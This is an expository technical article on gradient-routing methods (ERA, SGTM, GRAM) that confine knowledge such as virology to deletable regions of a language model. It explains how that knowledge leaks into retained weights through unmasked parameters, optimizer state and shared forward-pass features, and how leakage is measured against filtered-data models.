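# Leakage of Routed Knowledge into Parameters Outside the Designated Region of a Neural Network

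## What it means to confine knowledge to part of a network, and what counts as leakage

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them all together, and what the network learns ends up spread across them. This is inconvenient for some kinds of knowledge. For example, a developer might want one language model that helps a vetted laboratory with virology and a second version for everyone else that can't. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a training method that steers knowledge of virology into a designated set of weights, so that deleting those weights produces the second version. Leakage is the knowledge of virology that the other weights learn despite this steering.

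The designated region is the set of marked-off weights. Ablation means setting the region to zero, or switching it off, after training, and the retained parameters are the ones that remain. The forget set is the data whose knowledge belongs in the region, and the retain set is the data whose knowledge should survive ablation.

An older remedy is to leave the forget set out of training. This requires a separate training run for each version of the model, and the forget set is hard to identify. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the hazardous documents but is right about only 44% of those it flags, so a developer who relies on it discards more than 8% of the training data. If the confinement holds, routing produces both versions from one run and tolerates some bad labels.

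### How a network learns

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. In the forward pass, the layers process the input and produce a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how bad the predictions were. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. The backward pass works back from the loss through the layers to compute a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. An optimizer then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

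Take a single weight $w$ that multiplies an incoming value $x$ to give $y = wx$. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot x,$$

an error signal from above times a value from below. Both factors depend on the rest of the network, which matters once the rest includes a region that somebody plans to delete.

Most language models are transformers. The larger one that Shilov and colleagues trained, for example, has 254 million parameters and 16 blocks. An embedding table turns each token into a list of 1,024 numbers, and each block in turn adds to these numbers. The running list is called the residual stream, and all the layers read from it and write to it.

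Each block has an attention half and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) half. The attention half has 32 heads, each with its own query, key and value matrices, which determine what information to copy from which earlier tokens. An output projection, $W_O$, writes the result into the stream. In the MLP, the up-projection, $W_1$, expands the 1,024 numbers into 4,096 hidden units, and a simple nonlinear function sets how strongly each unit fires. The down-projection, $W_2$, turns the units back into 1,024 numbers and adds them to the stream. After the last block, the model compares the stream with the embedding table to score every possible next token.

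Each hidden unit has its own column of $W_1$, bias and row of $W_2$, and each head has its own three matrices and a slice of $W_O$. This makes a region easy to mark off. Shilov and colleagues set aside one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in every block. Zeroing the parameters of these heads and units stops them from adding anything to the stream. The embedding table, the normalisation layers that rescale the stream, and the biases that follow $W_O$ and $W_2$ don't belong to any head or unit. Every example passes through them, and they have to stay in the model after the deletion.

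### Gradient routing

A gradient mask is a set of multipliers applied to gradients during the backward pass. In gradient routing, the multipliers depend on the training example, so a virology paper and a cooking column can update different weights.

Let $v$ be some intermediate value in the network, and let its children $u$ be the values that the network computes directly from $v$. Ordinary backpropagation finds the derivative of the loss at $v$ by going through the children: for each one it multiplies the derivative at $u$ by the effect of $v$ on $u$, and then it adds up the products. Cloud and colleagues put a weight $\alpha$ in front of each term, chosen separately for each training example $z_i$:

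$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u \in \text{child}(v)} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)}\; \frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\; \frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

The tilde marks a derivative that already includes these weights. With every $\alpha$ equal to 1, the formula is ordinary backpropagation. An $\alpha$ of 0 blocks the gradient through the connection, so a parameter that example $i$ could update only through that connection gets no update from that example. A value between 0 and 1 makes the update through the connection smaller, and a negative value reverses its direction.

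The mask leaves the forward pass unchanged. The code replaces an activation with the mask times the activation plus (1 − mask) times a frozen copy, which has the same value but passes no gradient. If the activation is 3 and the mask is 0, the next layer still receives 0 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 3, but the gradient is zero. The whole network therefore still processes a virology sentence and helps to predict it, while the mask restricts only what the network learns from it.

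(The word "routing" has a second meaning in this field. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router selects which sub-networks, or experts, will process a token in the forward pass. Gradient routing is about which weights change.)

Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA), from the same 2024 paper, was the first procedure of this kind for removing knowledge from a language model. Cloud and colleagues added 64 neurons to each of the first five MLP layers of a small model that writes children's stories, and routed the tokens typical of stories about trees and forests to the new neurons. They then deleted those neurons and repaired the damage with a very short round of training on other stories. The mask varied by word. It was strongest for "tree", with a weight of −0.75 on the original neurons, milder for "bird", and not applied to "room".

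In 2025 Shilov and colleagues published Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), which masks the gradients of parameters, whereas ERA masked those of activations. On labelled forget examples, SGTM updates only the designated region. It also switches that region off during the forward pass on labelled retain examples, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several capabilities at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds one small module per capability to a shared core that every example uses. After training, the developer can switch off any combination of modules. The models they trained ranged from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

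ERA, SGTM and GRAM all train a model from scratch, whereas the newest work starts from a model that already has the knowledge. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, add new experts to a trained mixture-of-experts model and move hazardous knowledge into them. They acknowledge that some of it remains in the original experts and in parameters that the move never updates. After the deletion, they apply a small amount of RMU, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal representations of forget data. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, route unwanted behaviour into one of two small add-ons to a frozen model.

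### Four things that look like leakage

A model may still do unexpectedly well on virology after the developer deletes the region. There are four possible reasons, and each calls for a different response.

Knowledge can leak into retained parameters that the mask does not cover. A labelled forget example runs through the whole network, and these parameters learn from it if its gradient reaches them. Retained parameters that a method deliberately leaves unmasked are called joint parameters. ERA leaves whole layers unmasked, and GRAM deliberately lets forget data update its core some of the time. This kind of leakage can at least be identified in advance, since anyone with the training code can list the parameters and check which ones a routed example can update.

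Leakage can also occur when the mask works correctly but some labels are missing. An unlabelled forget example is treated like any other text, so it trains the whole network. When Shilov and colleagues routed the biology in English Wikipedia, they gave each article only the topic that a classifier scored highest, so an article labelled as medicine could contain a lot of biology. Once the designated region has specialised, it tends to take up part of the learning from unlabelled examples, an effect called absorption. The leakage metric of Shilov and colleagues estimates how much of that learning still ends up outside the region.

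Retained parameters may also adapt to the region while it is running, without ever learning from forget data directly. When a retained weight in a later layer learns from an ordinary sentence with the region on, its gradient depends on the incoming value $x$, which includes what the region has written into the residual stream, and on the error signal, which reflects the region's contribution to the prediction. The weight can come to rely on the region's output or learn to read it. In the Wikipedia run, 90% of the non-biology text was unlabeled, and the model trained on all of this unlabeled text with the region on and every weight free to change. Leakage of this kind is harder to estimate than leakage through a hole in the mask, because no forget example needs to be involved when the retained weight changes.

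Sometimes a network can do the forget task even though nothing has leaked, because ordinary data taught it enough. The clearest demonstration is a control experiment on images by Cloud and colleagues. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code (32 numbers here) and rebuilds the image from it. They trained it only on the handwritten digits 5 to 9, with no routing and no penalty on the code, and then trained a new decoder to rebuild all ten digits from half of the code. The average error per pixel was 0.08 both on 5 to 9 and on 0 to 4, even though the encoder had never been trained on 0 to 4. In their routed model, the error on 0 to 4 was 0.32, and the decoder could do little better than produce the same blur for all of those digits. The new decoder was trained on all ten digits, so some of the ability came from that training. But it could use only the information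 preserved in the code, so the strokes and loops the encoder learned from a digit like 8 are evidently enough to represent a 3 fairly well.

The same difficulty is more worrying in biology. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biological knowledge entails much of what a person would need to build a biological weapon, so a network might acquire the dangerous knowledge from harmless sources. This is a safety problem but not a failure of the mask, and closing more gradient paths won't reduce it.

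| Why the ablated model still does well | What would stop it | Would a model that never saw the forget set do as well? |
|---|---|---|
| A routed example reaches an unmasked retained parameter | A mask on every retained parameter | No |
| A forget example without a label trains the whole network | A label on every forget example | No |
| Retained parameters adapt to the region's output | Switching the region off whenever retained parameters learn | No |
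| Ordinary data teaches the task | Removing some of the ordinary data as well | Yes |

### The filtered-data model as the reference

The test for leakage, given in the last column of the table, compares the ablated model with a filtered-data model, which is trained without the forget set. The filtered-data model learned everything it can do from the retain set, so a perfectly confined model may be expected to do the same things. Only ability above that level may indicate leakage.

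A score of zero after ablation is the wrong reference for judging whether the routing worked, because it would mean that the ablation had destroyed knowledge the retain set legitimately taught. Zero is still a reasonable goal when the aim is to keep a capability from unauthorised users, and Roland and colleagues name it as the ideal for that reason. Those users' access is no less of a problem if the knowledge came from a harmless textbook.

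The comparison needs a scale, and raw loss is a poor one. Bringing the loss down from 10 to 9 takes very little training, because a model at that level is close to guessing, whereas going from 3 to 2 takes a great deal. Both groups therefore translate a loss into training compute. Roland and colleagues record the loss of an ordinary model, trained on all the data without routing, about a hundred times over its run, and fit a curve $L_i(s)$ for the loss on dataset $i$ after $s$ steps. Reading the curve backwards gives the number of steps at which the ordinary model had any given loss. The compute ratio of a model $M$ is

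$$\text{CR}(M, D_i) = \frac{L_i^{-1}(\text{loss of } M \text{ on } D_i)}{L_i^{-1}(\text{final loss of the ordinary model on } D_i)}$$

After ablation, a GRAM model with labels on only half of its training data had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the forget set, meaning that its loss there equalled that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. Shilov and colleagues report the compute penalty, which is one minus this ratio, here 40%. The penalty should be high on the forget set and low on the retain set. It can also be negative, as in the Wikipedia experiment, where the filtered models had penalties of −10% and −15% on general knowledge because the compute saved on biology was used for more training on other topics.

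The two groups build the scale differently. Roland and colleagues use successive points in the training of one model. Shilov and colleagues train four ordinary models of different sizes, from 34 million to 254 million parameters, each to completion, and fit a curve through the final losses. The two sets of figures are only roughly comparable, because a large model 60% of the way through training is not quite equivalent to a smaller model that has finished.

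With the scale in hand, the case for the filtered-data reference is easy to see. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories sorted into 48 topics, one of which was "A Deadline or Time Limit". A model that had never seen a story on that topic still scored 0.65 on it. GRAM, with the module for the topic switched off, scored 0.61. Measured against zero, this would look like a disaster, with more than half the knowledge still in place. Measured against 0.65 there is no sign of leakage at all. (Nor does the lower figure mean that GRAM beat a model with no exposure whatever. Its score on the core stories was slightly lower too, 0.94 against 0.96, so the whole model may just be a little weaker.)

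In the Wikipedia experiment, the filtered models had penalties of 95% and 96% on biology, or compute ratios of about 0.05. The ratio that counts as leak-free can evidently range from a twentieth to two thirds, depending on how much the forget set has in common with the rest of the data, and finding it requires training the reference. It also depends on model size. In the runs from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the filtered model's score on excluded subjects fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues speculate that a small model improves on any subject mostly by getting better at general language, which it can learn from any text, while a large model has more left to gain from text on the subject itself. If they are right, a reference trained at small scale will set the leak-free level too high for a large model.

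The reference also has to match the routed model in everything except the training data. When Cloud and colleagues retrained their autoencoder on the same digits, 5 to 9, with an added penalty that pushes the code towards zero, the error on the unseen digits rose from 0.08 to 0.27. Anyone who compared a routed model trained with the penalty against a filtered model trained without it would therefore attribute the penalty's effect to routing.

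The last difficulty is that a filtered-data model is only as good a reference as its filter allows. Shilov and colleagues could train a true reference for a model that had to forget Spanish, because the labels on their synthetic data were certain. Wikipedia's labels are not, so they trained two reference models. The weak filter removed the articles labelled as biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The first model may have picked up biology from the medical articles, while the second lacks much that it was supposed to know. The two barely differ on biology, but their penalties on the neighbouring subjects are 7% with the weak filter and 67% with the strict one, so whether routing seems to have removed too much there depends heavily on which model is the reference.

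## Which weights routed examples can still change, and what it costs to close them

An auditor can find the retained weights that a mask fails to protect by checking the gradient each one gets from a labelled forget example. This gradient is the product of an error signal and an incoming value, so to keep the example from changing the weight, a method must make one of these factors zero or discard their product before the optimizer uses it.

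### Masking activations and masking parameters

ERA masks activations at the output of a hidden unit, between the up-projection that feeds the unit and the down-projection that takes its output. On the backward pass, the mask blocks the error signal before it reaches the up-projection, so the up-projection receives no gradient. The down-projection can still change because its gradient is the product of the error signal and the unit's value. The error signal reaches the down-projection before the mask, and the unit's value is intact because the mask doesn't affect the forward pass.

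Take a layer with one output and two hidden units. The retained unit fires at 0.5 and the region's unit at 1. Their output weights are 0.2 and 0, and the target is 1. The layer produces

$$y = 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 1 = 0.1.$$

If the loss is half the squared error, the error signal is $y - 1 = -0.9$. The gradient is −0.9 × 0.5 = −0.45 for the retained output weight and −0.9 × 1 = −0.9 for the region's output weight. At a learning rate of 0.1, the retained weight moves from 0.2 to 0.245 and the region's from 0 to 0.09. The mask blocks the signal that would have continued to the retained unit, −0.9 × 0.2 = −0.18.

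With the region deleted, the output is 0.245 × 0.5 = 0.1225, up from 0.1 before the step. The forget example has changed the retained weight even though the mask worked as designed. If the method zeroes the gradient of the retained weight itself, as SGTM does, the weight stays at 0.2 and the output after deletion stays at 0.1.

The leak adds up over many steps. If the activations stay fixed and training continues until the output reaches 1, the output weights end at 0.56 and 0.72, and the model without its region produces 0.28. A fifth of the improvement is then outside the region. Under plain gradient descent, each unit's share of the improvement is proportional to the square of its activation, which puts a small region at a disadvantage. If 64 of 4,096 units were in the region and all 4,096 fired equally strongly, the retained units would account for 98% of the improvement. In practice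 the region gets a larger share, but only because its up-projection also learns, which makes its units fire strongly on forget text.

An activation mask also distorts some of the gradients it was meant to preserve. Suppose raising a region unit in an early layer by 1 raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.4 through a retained unit in a later layer, for a true effect of 0.6. Masking the later unit removes the second path from the gradient calculation, so training updates the early unit as if its effect were 1. SGTM computes every gradient normally and then discards those of the retained weights, so the region's gradients are correct.

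In ERA the two sides of a retained neuron can even pull against each other. For the word "tree", the weight of −0.75 pushes the up-projections of the original neurons away from predicting it, while their down-projections get the ordinary gradient and move towards it. For "bird" the mask is a blend of full routing and no routing, and the weight works out at about +0.27, so roughly a quarter of the normal gradient still reaches the original up-projections. Cloud and colleagues worried about a tug of war between the original and the added neurons and made some preliminary measurements. Compared with a model trained only on the retain set, ERA models had a higher loss on forget-story tokens that the method had not routed, but a lower loss on the routed tokens themselves. Open output weights would produce this pattern. (The comparison is a little unfair, since "tree" never occurs in the retain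 set and the other model had no chance to learn it.)

### The audit, weight by weight

The 254-million-parameter model of Shilov and colleagues is a convenient worked example because its parameter count can be calculated to the nearest thousand from its published dimensions. The designated region has 4.2 million weights, or 1.7% of the model. The table covers the remaining weights, and its third column is for the case where there is a mask on the output of every retained hidden unit and head in every block.

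| Retained weights | Share of the model | With a mask on activations | With SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-projection $W_1$ and its bias | 26% | Closed | Closed |
| Query, key and value matrices | 19% | Closed | Closed |
| Down-projection $W_2$ | 26% | Open | Closed |
| Attention output projection $W_O$ | 6% | Open | Closed |
| Biases that follow $W_2$ and $W_O$ | 0.01% | Open | Closed |
| Normalisation scales and shifts | 0.03% | Open | Open |
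| Token and position embeddings | 21% | Open | Closed, except in the Spanish experiment |

So masking activations protects less than half of the model, even when every block is masked. Attention follows the same pattern as the MLP. Masking a head's output stops routed examples from updating the query, key and value matrices below the mask, but they can still update $W_O$ above it.

Forget examples can also change the embedding table, because the error signal reaches it directly through the residual stream, regardless of the masks inside the blocks. The same table scores the next token, so a forget example that updates it can directly raise the score of the correct token.

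Shilov and colleagues prevent routed examples from updating the embedding table in the Wikipedia experiment. They allow these updates when the model has to forget Spanish, because many Spanish tokens never appear in the English stories. The table holds 40% of the weights in their largest bilingual model (64 million parameters) and 83% in the smallest (8 million). Routed stories can therefore change a much larger share of the small models' weights, which matters when comparing leakage across model sizes.

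Shilov and colleagues describe the set of joint parameters as empty by default, but in a footnote they include the normalisation weights in it. There are only 67,584 of these weights, too few to store many facts about biology. They could still make it easier for the model to use biology that the retained weights learned elsewhere. Shilov and colleagues report no separate test of the normalisation weights.

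A whole layer may also have no mask. ERA masks only the first five of its model's eight blocks, so routed tokens update the last three in the same way as any other text.

An audit of SGTM should also check whether retain examples change the designated region. For a labelled retain example, SGTM sets the region's parameters to zero, which makes their gradients zero too. The gradient for the region's rows of $W_2$ is zero because it is the product of the error and the hidden units' outputs, which are zero. The gradient for its columns of $W_1$ is zero because no error passes back through the zeroed rows of $W_2$.

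### What the optimizer can carry across

A weight can change even when its gradient is zero. AdamW, the optimizer in both SGTM and GRAM, moves each weight by a running average of its past gradients (the momentum) divided by the square root of a running average of their squares. It also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay). SGTM and GRAM both keep 90% of the first average and 95% of the second from one step to the next.

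When a forget example's gradient is masked to zero for a retained weight, momentum and weight decay still change that weight, but neither change depends on the example. If the weight has been receiving the same gradient for some time, its momentum falls to 0.9 of its value and the weight moves 92% as far as it did in the previous step. That momentum contains only gradients from examples that were allowed to change the weight. At SGTM's peak learning rate of 0.006 and decay of 0.1, weight decay shrinks the weight by 0.06% per step regardless of the text's content.

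Momentum causes a leak if the code masks gradients too late. AdamW adds a tenth of each gradient to the current step's momentum and spreads the rest over later steps. If the code lets the raw forget gradient into the running average and then restores the weight's old value, it blocks only that first tenth. The rest still changes the weight during later steps on ordinary text. Shilov and colleagues avoid this by zeroing the gradients before they reach the optimizer.

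Gradient clipping is a subtler way for forget examples to affect the retained weights. It scales down all the gradients in a step when their combined size exceeds a limit, which Roland and colleagues set at 1. If a step combines retain and forget examples, and the retained weights' gradient has size 0.8 while the region's has size 2, the combined size is 2.15. Clipping everything together then cuts the retained update to 0.46 of its length. The forget data changes how far the retained weights move, but not in which direction. This leaks one number per step, though it's hard to see how a model could store virology in it. Clipping each set of parameters separately removes this leak.

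Roland and colleagues give the core and each module a separate AdamW optimizer and credit the idea to Shilov and colleagues, whose own paper lists AdamW but doesn't describe separate copies. Neither paper gives a reason. The arithmetic suggests that the main benefit is to the region. With a single optimizer, one isolated gradient moves a weight nearly six times as far in total as one gradient in a steady stream, and most of the movement happens on later steps, when the model is training on something else. Weight decay meanwhile keeps eroding a module that rarely gets any data. A separate optimizer can pause, so the module's averages and its decay advance only when the module is learning. (In PyTorch, the software library that both GRAM and ERA use, an optimizer skips a weight with no gradient but not a weight with a gradient of zero, so this is easy to get wrong.)

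Gradient accumulation can also let forget examples change the wrong weights. To imitate a large batch, training code often sums the gradients of several small batches before taking a step. If some of these are forget batches and the code decides which weights to update only after summing, it can no longer separate out the forget gradients. Roland and colleagues prevent this by using frozen copies of the weights that shouldn't learn from each small batch. They compared this with their earlier scheme in a 200-million-parameter model, with one run of each. The score on retained domains rose from 0.75 to 1.11, and the score on deleted domains hardly changed (0.70 and 0.69). They think mixing did most of its harm by diluting the modules' small signal with core gradients. They call forget gradients in the core largely benign, since GRAM lets many of them in on purpose.

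### Five masks on the same model

Shilov and colleagues tested how much the open weights matter in a real model, using 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology, the forget set, made up 3.7% of the tokens. They measured the loss on biology, on the three neighbouring subjects that the strict filter also removes, and on general knowledge, with 5,000 held-out articles for each topic.

Of the five variants, all that used a region used one of the same size. The comparison uses whole training curves to find which of two models is worse at biology when both are equally good at the subjects they should keep. The models trained with the weak and strict filters serve as references.

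| Variant | What a labelled biology article can change outside the region | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full masking (standard SGTM) | Normalisation only | Better trade-off than either filter |
| Joint projection | Also $W_2$, $W_O$ and their biases, a third of the model | Lower loss than full masking on the subjects to keep, but a worse trade-off than either filter |
| Joint attention | Also every attention head, 53% of the model in all | As for joint projection |
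| Activation masking | Parts of the down-projections | Trade-off like the weak filter's, but slower training |
| The 2024 variant | Down-projections, and all layers without a mask | Trade-off like the weak filter's, but final losses like those of the weak filter after 20% of training |

Full masking and joint projection differ only in whether routed examples can change the output weights, so comparing them gives the cleanest evidence in the table. Allowing those changes moved the result from better than filtering to worse. A model trained without the biology articles would have known less biology than the joint projection model at the same level of general knowledge, and that difference is leakage by the filtered-data standard.

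The number of open weights explains only part of the ranking. The 2024 variant also leaves the output weights open, along with entire layers, yet it has a better trade-off than joint projection. One possible reason is that the variant's distorted gradients keep the open weights from learning anything well, including biology. Its very slow training is consistent with this, but Shilov and colleagues didn't isolate the cause.

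When the model reads a biology article, activation masking switches off the retained parameters in the forward pass, so the region has to make the prediction alone. Shilov and colleagues state that this doesn't block updates to the down-projections, but a row of $W_2$ gets no gradient while its hidden unit outputs zero. If the mask does set the retained units to zero, only the biases after the projections should be exposed to updates, and the poor result must come mostly from predicting text with only 1.7% of the network.

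### The price of closing everything

Full masking hurts performance even on subjects unrelated to biology. The finished model has a 5% compute penalty on general knowledge, while the filtered models did better there than an ordinary model.

Full masking does more harm to the version of the model that is meant to keep its biology knowledge. Before the region is ablated, the fully masked model has a penalty of 85% on biology, or a compute ratio of 0.15. The ratio is 0.05 for the weak filter's model, which never saw an article labelled as biology. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants the safe version, but it defeats the purpose for one who wants to give the full version to a vetted laboratory.

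The low score isn't surprising, because the mask lets about 137 million tokens of biology update only 4.2 million weights. The embedding of a technical term is therefore trained only on the articles outside biology that use it.

Shilov and colleagues then tried letting routed examples update more of the weights. In their loosest configuration, a labelled biology article can also update the embeddings and the MLP down-projections, which make up about 45% of the model's weights.

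| | Full masking | Embeddings and down-projections open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units in the region, per block | 64 | 256 |
| Penalty on biology before ablation | 85% | 30% |
| Penalty on biology after ablation | 99% | 88% |

With the region on, the loose model has a 3% penalty on the neighbouring subjects and does 1% better than the ordinary model on general knowledge. After ablation, its penalty on biology is 88%, compared with 95% for the weak filter. These penalties correspond to compute ratios of 0.12 and 0.05, so the retained weights contain more biology knowledge than they would have without the forget set. Given the small penalty on other subjects, this may be a good trade-off for many purposes.

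It isn't clear how much of the trade-off comes from opening the paths, because the loose configuration also has a region with four times as many hidden units and more labelled retain data on general topics. A larger region with everything else closed might have recovered some of the lost biology performance without the extra leakage. An intermediate configuration, with 128 units and only the down-projections open, can't separate these effects because it also changes the region's size.

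### Why GRAM can leave its core half open

GRAM seems to escape this trade-off. Its modules sit in the MLP layers, and each layer's output is the sum of a large core MLP and whichever modules are switched on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{1}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}), \qquad m_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

Here $E_1$ is the core MLP, and $m_i$ switches module $i$ on or off. The core also includes the embeddings, attention and normalisation. On a virology batch, the core and the virology module both run. The module always updates, and the core updates with probability $p_{\text{as}}$, which Roland and colleagues call the auxiliary spread. Any given batch can therefore change either all of the core's weights or none of them, so an auditor has no list of partly covered weights to check.

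The 800-million-parameter model used a setting of 0.5. It trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When every example was labelled, deleting the modules removed knowledge of the domains about as well as filtering did, and the core performed nearly as well as an ordinary model. With the virology module on, the model had a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology, compared with 0.15 on biology for SGTM's fully masked model.

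This seems odd because half of the virology batches updated hundreds of millions of weights that stayed in the model. Training also sampled the restricted domains at 3 times their natural share (4 times for Lisp). If that factor multiplies the number of batches, the core received updates from about 60 million tokens of virology, more than the dataset contains.

A sweep of the setting on the children's stories partly explains this. The figures are compute ratios, and the filtering row is the leak-free reference.

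| Share of auxiliary batches that update the core | Core topics | Retained auxiliary topics | Deleted auxiliary topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

Opening the core causes leakage. Across the sweep, the deleted topics gain 0.20 and the core topics only 0.07, so general improvement in the model can't explain the whole gain on deleted topics. But the sealed model starts well below the filtered one on both core and deleted topics. Its core MLP is slightly narrower than an ordinary one and learns nothing during the batches that go to the modules. At a setting of 0.3, the somewhat weaker core and a modest leak offset each other, so the model almost exactly matches the filtered one. A match at a single setting can therefore hide two errors, which is a good reason to sweep the setting.

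This explanation can account for less in the 800-million-parameter model, where the core MLP is full size and the core nearly matches an ordinary model. The small amount of restricted data probably matters more there. The four domains together make up 1% of the core data, compared with four of 48 topics in the story data. Even after the oversampling, only about one core update in 270 comes from virology. Each module also has 49 million weights for its 40 million tokens, about forty times as many weights per token as SGTM's region had for biology. A module that size can learn most of what its domain contains, and the better it predicts the text, the smaller the error signal that reaches the core.

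For comparison, Roland and colleagues also tested something close to a sealed core. They trained a model on core data alone, froze it, and taught it each domain through a small add-on called a low-rank adapter (LoRA), so no labelled virology text changed the frozen weights. At 800 million parameters, its removal scores were roughly equal to GRAM's, which is the best evidence that the half-open core did little harm to removal there. At 200 million, in single runs, the frozen core scored 0.61 on the deleted domains and GRAM scored 0.69, though the frozen core was also weaker on general text, at 0.94 against 0.99. They swept the core-update setting only on the children's stories. A developer with a larger share of restricted data, or with smaller modules, would have to repeat the sweep before relying on a setting of 0.5.

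## How the shared forward pass and shared features carry knowledge out

Even if a mask prevents every labelled forget example from updating the retained weights, those weights can still adapt to the designated region when they train on ordinary text while the region is active.

### What a later weight learns from the region

Let $r$ be everything the retained parameters have written into the residual stream by the time it reaches some later block, and let $g$ be everything the region has written. A retained weight matrix $W$ in that block reads the sum, so (leaving normalisation aside) it computes $a = W(r+g)$. If $\delta$ is the error signal at $a$, the gradient of $W$ is

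$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta\,(r+g)^{\top} = \delta r^{\top} + \delta g^{\top}.$$

The last term is proportional to the region's output $g$, so it is present whenever the region is on while $W$ is being trained. The only sure way to remove it is to switch the region off, which makes $g$ zero. The region also affects $r$, because retained blocks in lower layers have already taken $g$ as input and added their own outputs. The error signal $\delta$ depends on the region too. If the region already predicts the next word well, $\delta$ is small and the retained weights learn little from the sentence.

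Suppose a later unit is trained to output 1 on an ordinary sentence. The retained parameters write a signal of 1 into the residual stream, and the designated region writes a signal of 1 in another direction. The unit's weights on these two signals start at 0 and get identical gradients, so both end at 0.5. Deleting the region therefore cuts the output to 0.5, and the unit loses half of what it learned from the ordinary sentence, even though it was not trained on any forget examples.

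The same algebra tells us when something the region computed can outlast it. One training step at learning rate $\eta$ changes $W$ by $-\eta\,\delta(r+g)^{\top}$. After the deletion, a new input produces a stream $r'$, and the stored change adds

$$-\eta\,\delta\,(r\cdot r' + g\cdot r')$$

to the block's computation. The part that came from the region matters only through $g\cdot r'$, the overlap between what the region used to write and what the retained parameters write now. With no overlap, the weight has learned to read a signal that never arrives. With some overlap, the region's old output goes on affecting predictions. Some overlap is likely, since a model with more than 1,024 features in a stream of 1,024 numbers can't keep them all at right angles.

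Normalisation also makes the strength of every other signal depend on the region's output, because it divides the stream by its overall size, which includes that output. If the output is half the size of the rest of the stream and at right angles to it, deleting the region makes every other signal 12% stronger at the next block.

### Dependence and leakage

Dependence means that the retained parameters need the designated region for ordinary tasks, so ablating the region lowers performance on the retain data. Leakage means that knowledge routed to the region is also stored outside it, so performance on the forget data survives ablation. A model can have either problem without the other. A little more training on ordinary text can repair dependence, but it does not remove leaked knowledge.

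Dependence can also make the confinement look better than it is, because a model with damaged language skills predicts forget text badly too. Cloud and colleagues saw this in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss on a collection of hazardous-biology texts by 1.69 and the loss on ordinary educational web pages by even more, 1.94. They then trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary text and briefly on two of the biology texts. Afterward, the loss was only 0.03 above its original value on the web pages and 0.18 above on the biology texts.

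So nearly all of the first jump was damage to general language ability. Its quick repair suggests that the retained weights still held most of the ordinary knowledge but had come to depend on the region's output. But some of that knowledge may have been in the region itself, since the masks applied only to the routed words and ordinary text could also train the region.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) give a cleaner demonstration in *Memorization Sinks*, a study of how to confine text that a model has memorised word for word. They trained a medium-sized language model on 20,000 children's stories that it saw once and 100 stories that it saw 128 times each. In every MLP layer, the repeated stories could update only one group of neurons, and the other stories could update only the rest. Deleting the first group raised the loss on new stories, even though the ordinary stories had never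 updated those neurons, and the increase grew as training went on.

They also prove a version of this result for a two-layer linear network. After the deletion, its outputs differ from those of a network that never saw the memorised example, and the minimum difference increases with training. The proof relies on the effect described above, in which the memorising neuron's activation changes the updates to its neighbours. This shows that masking gradients alone doesn't reproduce a filtered-data model. It doesn't prove leakage, because the outputs may differ in ways unrelated to the memorised text.

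(The masked model was also worse than an ordinary one before any deletion. The repeated stories made up about two fifths of everything it read, and the general neurons could learn nothing from them.)

### Switching the region off on ordinary text

The methods differ greatly in how often they switch the region off on ordinary text.

| Training run | Share of ordinary text on which a given region is on |
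|---|---|
| ERA | 100% |
| SGTM, Wikipedia | 90% |
| SGTM, English and Spanish stories | 75% |
| GRAM, children's stories | 12.5% |
| GRAM, web text and papers | 5% |

SGTM's results depend on how much of the ordinary text has a retain label, which was a quarter of the English stories in the bilingual experiment and a tenth of the non-biology text in the Wikipedia experiment.

In the example with two signals, the unit gives the right answer both with and without the region only if its weights are 1 and 0. Training moves the weights towards those values if the region is ever off, but slowly. If the region is off at one step in ten, the unit's dependence on it fades about 38 times more slowly than it formed, and at one step in four, about 14 times more slowly. Where the region supplies something the retained weights can't, the dependence may not fade at all. With the region off at one step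 in ten, training then settles on a compromise that gives nine times as much weight to performance with the region on as to performance with it off.

GRAM does the opposite by default, keeping its modules off on core text, but it turns on one module at random for some core batches. Roland and colleagues set the probability of this at 0.5 for the model trained on children's stories and 0.2 for the model trained on web text and papers. With four modules, each one is on for an eighth or a twentieth of the core batches, respectively. This trains the core to work with a module running, since it might otherwise work badly when the developer turns one on. Setting the probability too high harms both core and retained capabilities, because the random modules interfere.

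Dependence on a module has little chance to form under these settings. To check this, Roland and colleagues gradually scaled one module's output from zero to full strength in a trained model. The module's own capability rose to the level of an ordinary model, while performance on core text didn't change. But this protection weakens when labels are missing. In GRAM's half-labelled experiment, every module was on for every unlabelled batch, so each one ran on at least half of the ordinary text.

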